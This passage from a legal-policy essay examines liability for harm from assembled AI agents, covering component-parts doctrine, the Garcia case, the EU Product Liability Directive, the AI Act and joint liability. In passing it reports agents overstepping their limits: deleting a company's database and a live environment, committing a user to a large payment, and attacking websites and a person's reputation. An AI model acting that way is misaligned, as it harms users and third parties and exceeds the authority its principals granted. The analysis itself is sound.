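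Under this rule, a company that sells the same model to everyone through a public interface looks like an ordinary component supplier. It would have a weaker claim to that status if its engineers helped a customer choose an agent's tools and decide when the agent could act without approval.

The PocketOS case is harder because it had two assemblers. Cursor joined Anthropic's model to its own scaffold and sold the result as a coding agent, and PocketOS gave that agent access to files containing a Railway token. An assembler at one stage can therefore be a component supplier at the next. Cursor could say it had nothing to do with the token. PocketOS could reply that coding agents are supposed to read files, so an agent that uses any credential it finds is defective before a customer connects it to anything. PocketOS's argument seems better on that point, though it doesn't excuse the old backup.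 Railway might also be liable if a court considered it a defect that its interface allowed irreversible deletion without confirmation.

### Google as an alleged component maker

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the doctrine to a language model. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the app. Its founders had previously developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app.

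In May 2025 the judge allowed the claim against Google to continue, holding that Garcia's allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided computing power without which the app could not have existed. She also alleged that the model's humanlike manner was a defect that had contributed to her son's death. Showing only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been enough.

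The judge distinguished an earlier case in which a supplier's work with a carmaker on the design of its seats did not amount to substantial participation. It isn't obvious why providing computing power should count for more than helping to design a seat. Her reasoning on a separate claim, that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, is more useful. She noted that Google had tailored its services to the company's needs and did not offer them to the general public. A similar distinction would protect a model company that sells standard access, but not one that works closely with an assembler.

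The claims against the app's maker also continued. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged design defects.

Neither ruling decided what had happened, because a judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied making any part of the app. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the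 parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or ask to reopen it. *Garcia* therefore shows that a claim against a technology supplier can survive an early challenge, but it doesn't show whether the claim would win at trial.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union has put a stronger version of the assembler view into legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information and bare source code do not count as products.

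A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court deciding this has to consider how other products, including those connected to it, might foreseeably affect it. If every component works properly but the combination is unsafe, the finished product can therefore be defective, and its manufacturer is then liable.

The directive's preamble goes further, stating that a manufacturer whose design lets a product develop behavior that nobody expected should still answer for any harm that behavior causes. The preamble guides courts but does not create duties by itself. The manufacturer also has a defense if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

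Components include software and "related services", which are digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The manufacturer answers for a defective component if the component's connection to the product was within its control, meaning that it made the connection itself, authorized it or consented to it. Making a connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component is not enough to count as consent.

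If a company sold Dana's assistant with another firm's mail connector and presented the connector as part of the product, the company would answer for the connector's defects. It probably wouldn't answer for defects in a connector that Dana found online and installed herself.

The connector's maker could be liable too, and Dana could claim the full amount from either company. But the connector's maker would not be liable if it proved that the assistant's design, or instructions from the assistant's manufacturer, had caused the defect. This rule is similar to section 5, except that the supplier has to prove that the fault lay with the assembler.

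Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a finished product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into commercial service, also becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not anticipated in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. Giving a writing aid the power to spend money might qualify, but adding a tool to a scaffold designed for adding tools might not, because the scaffold's maker should have foreseen it. Modifiers are not liable if they can prove that the defect was in a part that the modification did not affect.

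The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers, answers for the software's defects. The exclusion ends if the suppliers charge for the software, or if they collect personal data in exchange and use that data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

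### What a victim can prove and recover

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

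The most important provision for AI applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or its link to the damage. The victim then need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. Someone injured by an assembled product may therefore not need to know whether the model or the scaffold failed, though the company can still rebut the resulting presumption.

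The directive covers only some kinds of loss, however, and only individuals can claim:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Family photos that an assistant deletes from Dana's computer | Yes, unless she can get them back at no cost |
| The rental firms' booking records in the PocketOS case | No, because the firms used the data professionally |
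| The shop's second $180 | No, because the loss was purely financial |
| Damage to Shambaugh's reputation | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for agents that handle money. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive would not make a company that sells an agent under its own brand pay for lost money. Even if the four incidents from 2026 had happened in Europe under the new rules, those rules would not clearly have covered any of the known losses.

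Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, and some are late. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In September the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) listed twelve countries with draft legislation and seven without a published draft, including France and Ireland. Lithuania and Croatia had already acted.

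A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has put it into national law. A victim in a country that is late in doing so may have to rely on older rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The national laws may also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts differ on disclosure, nonmaterial damages and the defense for undiscoverable defects. The directive allows some variation on the last two, but it aims for uniform rules.

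### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU AI Act is a safety law and does not create a general right to compensation. But if a product fails to meet a safety rule, a court may presume under the Product Liability Directive that it is defective, which can help the victim's claim.

The Act mainly divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and nonprofessional, so Dana would not legally be a deployer.

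The Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring and credit decisions. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Whether a system is high-risk often depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

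Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already in use or on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a company sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants, for example, the company becomes the provider. The original provider no longer has that role for the altered system, but it must supply information and technical access. It does not have this duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

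The provider of a high-risk system also needs written agreements with the companies that supply its tools, services and components. These agreements must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, which partly answers an assembler's complaint that it can't see inside the parts. Publicly available open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

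Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, and an adjustment that took 10²² operations would use a thousandth of the threshold. Adding a memory file, a timer and tools involves no training, so an assembler can be the provider of an agent without becoming the provider of its model. The threshold is the same whether or not the model runs an agent.

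Many of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the final package weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, date meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. Stanciuc also reports that the Commission is nevertheless investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by agents.

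Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether these laws are enough. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

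Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation, since the Act gives victims no general claim for damages. The phone charger is also too simple a comparison, because a charger usually has one obvious manufacturer. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, about this difficulty in assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

### What "intended purpose" means when nobody intended the behavior

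The AI Act assumes that somebody decides what a system is for. Suppose a company assembles an assistant to schedule job interviews and gives it the applicants' files so it can find their phone numbers. One week there are more applicants than interview slots, so the assistant ranks the applicants and invites only the top twenty. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but nobody changed the assistant's intended purpose. The company could argue that it assembled a scheduling tool that never legally became a high-risk system.

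One reply is that intended purpose under the Act depends on documents and advertising, not just private thoughts, so a company that promised to "handle recruitment from start to finish" could hardly deny that choosing applicants was part of the purpose. This would catch companies that make vague promises, but it might encourage others to write "scheduling only" in the instructions while leaving the assistant's access unchanged.

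The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition seems to fit agents, but the duty to plan for such misuse falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the company argues that it never provided a high-risk system.

The Product Liability Directive avoids much of this problem because liability depends on how safe the public is entitled to expect a product to be. A manufacturer can be liable for a danger it never intended. Unfortunately, this would not help the rejected applicants, because the directive excludes discrimination and income lost from a missed job unless they result from a kind of damage it covers. The directive has a good test for unintended behavior, but the list of relevant uses is in another European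 law.

Regulators could combine the two by judging an assembler partly on what it enabled the system to do. The scheduling assistant needed phone numbers, not whole applications. Someone chose to give it the applications and the power to send invitations, which let it rank people even though nobody intended it to. This approach works well for narrow tools but is less helpful for a general assistant, which people buy because it can do many things. Its maker might have to treat nearly every high-risk use as a possible purpose.

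### A company as the assembler

The assembler view works best for a company that sells a finished agent. The company chooses the parts, can test them together, and can refuse to sell a combination it can't make safe. It can also include the cost of insurance in the price it charges customers.

A failure at Amazon shows why it can be useful to ask who put the system together. Medsker and Virmani report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a defect in a service that tracks customers' cloud spending when it decided to delete and rebuild the live environment, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. But Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve certain changes had been written for human engineers, and the company had never extended it to the agent. The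 engineer may have made a mistake, but Amazon had assembled a system that gave an agent powerful permissions without this check.

Small companies are in a more difficult position. Suppose a five-person firm sells a home assistant built on a large company's model. A defect in the model injures a customer, and the firm has to pay €300,000. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can take away the customer's claim. But the model company may have used its bargaining power to make the firm promise not to seek reimbursement, leaving the firm to pay for a defect it could neither see nor fix. The directive expressly permits such waivers in favor of small software suppliers. Whether a large supplier could enforce one would depend on national law.

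### A hobbyist as the assembler

A hobbyist usually both assembles and deploys the tools, so this view often leads to the same answer as the deployer view. MJ Rathbun's owner did both. Holding that person responsible seems fair, but the owner is anonymous and is no easier to find under this view.

Dana is a harder case, because she may not have understood that she was assembling anything. If a company sold her the scaffold, the company is a better candidate, because it knew that people would connect the software to their mail and she only had to accept the defaults. This is particularly true if setup turned the timer on.

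Under the EU's product liability directive, Dana usually wouldn't be liable. Someone who makes a product for personal use can count as a manufacturer, but isn't liable unless they placed it on the market or put it into service commercially. Volunteers who wrote the scaffold and supplied it for free outside a commercial activity would also be exempt. A victim could still pursue the model company, but only if the model itself was defective. If only the combination was unsafe, nobody might be liable under the directive, and the victim would have to show under national law that someone had been careless.

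The boundary between hobby and business can also be unclear. Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria, builds his own tools with Claude Code and plans to start testing his app RockerMail with other users in mid-December. He believes that someone who only uses a tool internally is not a manufacturer, but becomes one by offering it to customers. He also suspects that a business could not avoid liability by giving the tool away on its website. That seems right, because the directive covers products supplied for free in the course of a commercial activity.

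Exempting hobbyists protects people who share useful software for free. It also makes the law weakest where the assembler is least likely to test the combination. A company that supplies a commercial scaffold can reduce this problem by shipping it with a limit on reminders and a timer that stays off until the user turns it on.

### An AI coordinator as the assembler

Now suppose that the two agents that recovered Dana's $180 twice came from different companies, and an AI coordinator selected them while it was running. Both agents worked as advertised, but the coordinator never notified the second that the first had succeeded.

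Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that such systems strain the component-parts doctrine, which assumes that somebody has chosen the components in advance. Here the coordinator's developer never specified the two agents, and Dana may not even know that the coordinator used them. A court would have to decide whether the developer assembled the product even though its software put the parts together and no person chose them. Srinivasan sees a similar problem in the AI Act, because responsibility can be split among model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers.

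The Product Liability Directive does not settle the question either. The coordinator's developer could argue that it only made connections technically possible, which does not amount to consent. A victim could answer that the developer's own software made the connection, so the developer did more than allow it. The victim's reading seems stronger when the product's main function is to find and combine other agents, but no court has decided this yet.

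Among other options, Srinivasan suggests a rebuttable presumption that the coordinator's developer bears primary responsibility. The developer would have to answer unless it could show that someone else should, perhaps because one of the selected agents was defective or the deployer had removed a safeguard. This would give victims a starting point, and it would work better if the agents kept records of their exchanges.

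The developer can fairly object that it couldn't have tested every combination. If the coordinator can choose from 50 agents, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. But the developer can limit the choice to eight approved agents, for example, which leaves 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. It can also write rules that apply to any combination, such as requiring the coordinator to stop every related task once the refund arrives. The developer can see the need for that rule without knowing which two agents will work on Dana's refund.

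The presumption would be harder to justify for a coordinator that can use any agent on the internet, since its developer might have to answer for companies it had never heard of. Developers would probably respond by using short lists of approved agents. That would make the systems easier to test but also favor large companies whose agents were already on the lists.

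## The view that the whole supply chain should answer together

Supporters of shared responsibility think a victim shouldn't have to work out who assembled a system before suing. In the PocketOS case, there were two candidates for the assembler. Cursor, Railway and PocketOS could each have prevented the loss of the database, so on this view it is arbitrary to blame only one of them. Supporters would let the car rental firms, which could do little about the loss, collect from any company whose fault contributed. The companies could then argue about how much each owed.

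Knowledge of the risks is also divided. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a business that uses the model may know nothing about those weaknesses. Suppliers keep some information confidential. Other risks appear only when the parts run together, so nobody could have warned of them beforehand. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't put every duty on one party. They would keep the business that uses the AI as the main responsible party, but also hold suppliers accountable according to their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the work, and keeping business customers primarily responsible suits a large supplier, though Reed and colleagues say the views are their own.

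*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also argues, from the economics of accidents, that if several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to spend money on prevention. At present, the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory that caused the error is not.

### Who bears the missing share

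Suppose an agent destroys a firm's records, causing a $1 million loss. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the deployer, which is bankrupt, and the rest to the assembler (25%), the model developer (15%) and the tool provider (10%).

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the firm recovers $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the firm can collect the whole $1 million from any of the other three, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the rest. If the court divides the deployer's missing half in proportion to the remaining shares, the result is:

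| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Assembler | 25% | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Model developer | 15% | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Tool provider | 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss left with the victim | 0% | $500,000 | $0 |

If the deployer could pay, each party would end up bearing its own share under either rule. The rules differ in who bears the loss when one party can't pay. Joint liability then doubles the tool provider's bill for a reason unrelated to its conduct, which seems unfair, but the other rule leaves half the loss with a victim who did nothing wrong.

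As a compromise, many American states hold a defendant liable for the full damages only if its share of the fault is above a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). With a 51% threshold, no defendant in the example would be liable for the full damages, and the victim would again recover $500,000. If the deployer's share were 60%, only the deployer would be liable for the full amount, and it has no money.

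The same researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

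They propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because joint liability covers only the defendants' shares. If jurors assigned the victim ten more percentage points of fault, the victim would still lose $100,000 of a $1 million claim. The experiment treated the company behind the AI as a single deployer, so it doesn't show how jurors would divide fault along a supply chain.

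A 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when automated systems contribute to discrimination in important decisions.

### The expert group's "commercial and technological unit"

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered a form of joint liability designed for products with several makers. The European Commission set up the group, but its members worked independently.

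One of their examples is a smart alarm that fails to alert the police during a burglary. One company made the alarm, a second made the smart home equipment, and a third developed the software ecosystem that connects them. The three have contracts about how their products work together and how to market them. If the homeowner can show that one of the three was at fault, but not which one, she can collect her whole loss from any of them.

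The group calls such a combination a "commercial and technological unit". Courts would look at whether the companies market the parts together, how much the parts depend on one another, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. The homeowner's internet provider would normally fall outside the unit, because a smart home needs a connection but not one from a particular company.

The group's main reason is that a single manufacturer used to make the whole alarm, and a victim shouldn't be worse off because the industry has reorganized. Otherwise, companies might split up a product to hide which part caused a failure. The members of a unit can also agree in advance how to divide the cost of accidents, which their customers can't do.

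In the PocketOS case, Cursor and Anthropic might form a unit, because Cursor's agent ran on Anthropic's model. Railway looks more like the internet provider, since the agent reached it only because PocketOS was a customer. If Dana found the scaffold and connected her mail account herself, the suppliers of her assistant never cooperated, so they probably aren't a unit.

A more basic limit is that the victim must show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that creates liability. This works when a part failed and nobody can tell which one, but not when every part worked properly and only the combination was dangerous. Joint liability determines from whom a victim can collect, but another rule must first make the companies liable. The assembler view provides such a rule by treating the unsafe combination as the assembler's defective product.

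### Three regimes for three kinds of system

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, doubt that one rule can cover every kind of system. They restate the scheme from their 2021 book, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, which matches the rule to how people and machines work together.

| Regime | When it applies | Who pays | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
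| Principal liability | A user delegates a task, and the software's own wrongful decision causes the loss | The user | A trading computer loses an investor more than $20 million |
| Enterprise liability | People and software work so closely that nobody can attribute the decision to either | The network of companies and people involved, starting with the producer | Journalists and their software wrongly accuse someone of misconduct |
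| Fund liability | Interconnected algorithms cause the loss together | A fund that the industry pays for | The 2010 "flash crash" on US financial markets |

Enterprise liability comes closest to making the whole supply chain share responsibility. The victim would usually sue the producer, who could then recover money from the other companies in the chain according to their "network share". A company's share depends on how much it benefits from the system and how much control it has over it. A company with a 15% share of a $1 million loss would owe the producer $150,000.

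The fund is for cases where looking for a responsible party is hopeless, such as the flash crash, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than any person could intervene. A regulator would run the fund, collect contributions according to market share, and order companies to change their systems, perhaps by slowing trades. Victims would still have to show that the algorithms' conduct broke a legal duty, so an ordinary fall in the market wouldn't qualify.

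The scheme gives some surprising results for composite systems. At PocketOS, the decision to delete the database clearly came from the agent, so principal liability would probably apply and PocketOS would have to pay its customers. Product liability claims against the suppliers would remain possible, but the deployer would bear most of the liability in the case where control was most evenly divided. One company ran all of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a fund seems unnecessary there too, even though the agents look like an interconnected swarm. A fund would fit better if thousands of shopping and customer service agents from different companies caused losses by reacting to one another.

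Beckers and Teubner apply the regimes in order. A victim can turn to enterprise liability only if principal liability fails, and to the fund only if both do. A victim might therefore spend a lot of money arguing about which kind of system caused the harm. That could be easier than tracing a decision through several companies' software, but it still leaves the victim with some of the work of identifying the cause. Another weakness is that a careful company and a careless one with the same market share would pay the same amount into the fund.

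### Unaccountability built into the arrangement

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements of companies, people and software, nobody can be accountable in Bovens's sense, however hard they try. They call this "constitutive unaccountability". They derived 20 conditions that can produce it from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They then found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security study and Shambaugh's account of MJ Rathbun's attack.

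Their evidence includes hundreds of contributors with no designated owner, an agent that can rewrite its own instructions, and the open-source MIT license, which disclaims liability along the whole chain. But the total of 17 is less striking than it looks, because some of the conditions, such as the lack of legal personhood, are present in every AI system, and the researchers concede that choosing such an autonomous system may have raised the count. The license also applies to fewer people than they suggest. It is an agreement with people who use the software, and Shambaugh, who was harmed by the software but didn't use it, never accepted the license.

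The study ranks the conditions by how hard they are to fix. Companies can fix some with existing measures, such as putting a named person in charge. Most need new rules or different commercial incentives. No reform can give software the capacity for remorse or make punishment mean anything to it. In those cases, according to the study, making people liable regardless of fault can only move or contain the problem. Joint liability has the same limit, because it can get a victim paid without anyone explaining what happened.

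Some of the problem comes from how engineers divide their work. They usually build software in modules so that each person can ignore the details of everyone else's work. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects, conducted shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Many of them recognized that AI could cause harm but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job.

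One engineer had combined open-source components into a translation demo. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because others had written it, and he thought the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. If a customer's pipe became a gun barrel, he didn't see how he could have stopped it. Engineers who worked closer to the finished product felt they had more control over how people used it.

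Newer work suggests that little has changed. In the interviews for *No One to Blame*, a machine learning engineer said AI developers could, like Boeing blaming a supplier, say they were only using someone else's component. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes supply chains in which companies often disclose little about what they depend on or who depends on them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, reports that model developers may lack data about real users, while application developers can't see how the model's designers made their decisions. But the review found relatively little research on supply chains. The *No One to Blame* interviews record what engineers think about responsibility, not whether their products cause more accidents. Their only support for shared liability is that an employer that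 might have to pay for the next company's mistakes would have a reason to ask what that company was doing.

### Contracts and the institute's indemnity clause

A powerful supplier can escape much of the effect of joint liability by making another party indemnify it, which means promising to pay the supplier's share of the damages. In the $1 million example, an assembler that had indemnified the model developer would pay the developer's $300,000 on top of its own $500,000.

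Under the Future of Life Institute's product bill, which Tsalidis drafted, frontier developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped a defective model cause harm would be jointly and severally liable. Anyone who paid more than a fair share could seek contributions from the others. Courts would divide the cost according to how much each party contributed to the harm and the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Any promise to indemnify a frontier developer against liability under the act would be void, even one signed after the accident.

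This protection would not stop a large deployer from making a small software supplier indemnify it. Joint liability would also apply only if the *model* was defective, so the bill, like the expert group's proposal, would not cover cases where only the combination is unsafe. A tool provider such as Railway may not fit any of the three categories, while Dana would count as a deployer just because she uses a model. If her conduct was legally a cause of the shop's loss, the shop could try to collect the full amount from her.

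Under this wording, each party is jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A defendant could argue that this phrase limits its liability to its own share, which would turn joint liability back into several liability. The section on contributions suggests that the institute meant something broader, but a legislature could avoid the dispute by removing the phrase.

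The bill cites no evidence for its claim that frontier developers routinely push liability onto smaller companies by contract. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports more cautiously that software providers have shifted responsibility for managing risks onto users in some settings, and warns that this works badly when users have no practical control. After the attack on Hugging Face, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to require contracts with their agent suppliers that cover liability, security, logging and notice of incidents. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but Dana is in no position to ask for them.

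Congress hasn't settled the matter for consumers either. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a July 2026 bill, would give people the right to use shopping agents on large online platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't specify who bears the losses when an agent buys something its user never authorized.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) therefore proposed a joint duty that developers couldn't pass down the supply chain. Developers and deployers would both have to correct unlawful results quickly, since a fix may need changes from each.

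### What insurance can and can't do

Insurance could make joint liability easier to bear, if companies can buy it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced a liability policy for small businesses in March 2026. Ordinary policies may also cover some claims, but Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has drafted optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can use from January 2026.

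If one company's insurance excludes AI, the other companies can end up paying more. Suppose the assembler in the $1 million example has no cover for AI and goes bankrupt along with the deployer. The model developer would then pay $600,000 and the tool provider $400,000, four times its own share.

Yao warns that insurance settles who pays but not who is responsible, and that insured companies may become careless. Yao suggests that insurers could consider an agent's logs when setting premiums.

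The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered compulsory insurance most suitable where harm is frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to be able to pay. It also saw a danger in requiring insurance too early. Insurers may refuse to cover new risks they can't calculate, and if nobody sells the required policy, the technology is in effect banned. A cap on liability might persuade insurers to offer cover, but victims would bear any losses above it. The group also recommended a fund, similar to Europe's arrangements for uninsured drivers, for harm caused by technology that is uninsured or whose operator can't be identified. Such a fund would suit cases where the deployer is anonymous, provided it covered the kind of harm involved.

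### Small suppliers and volunteers

The best argument against joint liability is that the tool provider has to pay $400,000. If it is a three-person company, it may be paying mainly for the decisions of much larger firms. It could also have to pay the whole $1 million first and then pursue the others for contributions, and it may go out of business before it can do that.

One solution is to exclude remote suppliers from shared responsibility. The expert group would usually exclude a general-purpose internet provider, and the institute's bill excludes people whose contributions were too remote to be a proximate cause. Either approach would probably exclude a mail service that thousands of products use in the same way, but not a small company that builds a connector for one particular agent.

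Another solution is to limit minor contributors to their own shares. If this limit applied to companies with less than 20% of the fault and only the deployer was bankrupt, the tool provider would pay $100,000, the model developer $150,000 and the assembler the remaining $750,000. The victim would still recover everything. But the limit would also protect the model developer, which might be the richest company in the chain. Basing the limit on a company's size instead of its share of the fault would address the concern about small suppliers more directly.

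A volunteer who publishes a free scaffold earns nothing from it and can't pass on the cost of insurance, so the simplest response to joint liability is to stop publishing. The institute's bill does not exempt volunteers. Its definition of a distributor covers only people acting in the course of business, but its definition of a deployer covers anyone who integrates a frontier model or makes one available. Lawmakers could add an exemption like the European Union's, but it would leave victims with fewer people to sue when an individual, not a company, has assembled the free parts.

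### Shared blame and the incentive to take care

Sharing liability may also make each party less careful. Yao describes a case reported by The New York Times in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks the developer, the tool provider or the deployer might be liable for failing to limit such commitments. A spending cap from any one of them might have prevented the sponsorship deal, so each could hope that another would add one.

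Suppose a tool provider could spend $30,000 to remove a 10% chance of a $1 million loss. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm. But if the provider expects to pay only 10% of any loss, the precaution saves it only $10,000. Even if the deployer goes bankrupt and the provider's share doubles, the saving is $20,000, which is still less than the precaution costs, so the provider doesn't buy it.

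Courts can correct this by setting shares according to who could have prevented the harm. A tool provider that expects to bear more than 30% of the loss saves money by buying the precaution. The other companies could also pay for it. With the deployer bankrupt, the assembler expects to pay $50,000 and the model developer $30,000, so they would gain by sharing the full $30,000 cost of the precaution. The expert group had this kind of agreement in mind for companies that already have contracts with one another. It is much less likely among suppliers that have never heard of each other, as is usual when someone like Dana connects the parts.

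*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes instead that each party's share depend on how much its intent, at its own stage of development, shaped the harmful output. Borrowing from Superfund, the American system for cleaning up polluted sites, it would make each company show why it should pay less, which would spare victims most of the work of dividing the blame. But intent is an awkward measure for behavior that no party intended, and it could leave the tool provider with a small share even when it had ignored a $30,000 fix. The ability to prevent the harm seems a better basis for setting the shares.

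## The view that law should attach to agency itself

The views so far concern which of the people and companies around a system should answer for it. Another view bases legal duties on what the system can do. If the danger comes from software that can pursue a goal, use tools and keep going without supervision, the law could impose duties wherever software has that combination of abilities, no matter who supplied the parts.

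This approach is most attractive for systems that nobody meant to build. How Europe's AI Act applies often depends on the purpose a provider has written down, and nobody listed debt recovery as a purpose of Dana's writing aid. A rule based on agency would depend instead on what the system did.

Most supporters of this view want a system's agency to create duties for people, such as keeping records or approving risky actions. Some want to give the system a legal identity, so that it could own property and a victim could sue it.

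### Measuring agency

A duty that starts with agency needs a way to recognize it. Alan Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe four marks of an agentic system, all of which come in degrees:

- underspecification, meaning that it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, meaning that its actions affect the world without a person stepping in;
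- goal-directedness, meaning that it behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective;
- long-term planning, meaning that it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

Dana's model had little direct impact and no long-term plan when it only wrote emails for her to send. The finished assistant uses the same model but has much more direct impact and does much more long-term planning. However, the list has no cutoff, and Chan and colleagues stress that recognizing a system's agency doesn't take responsibility away from people.

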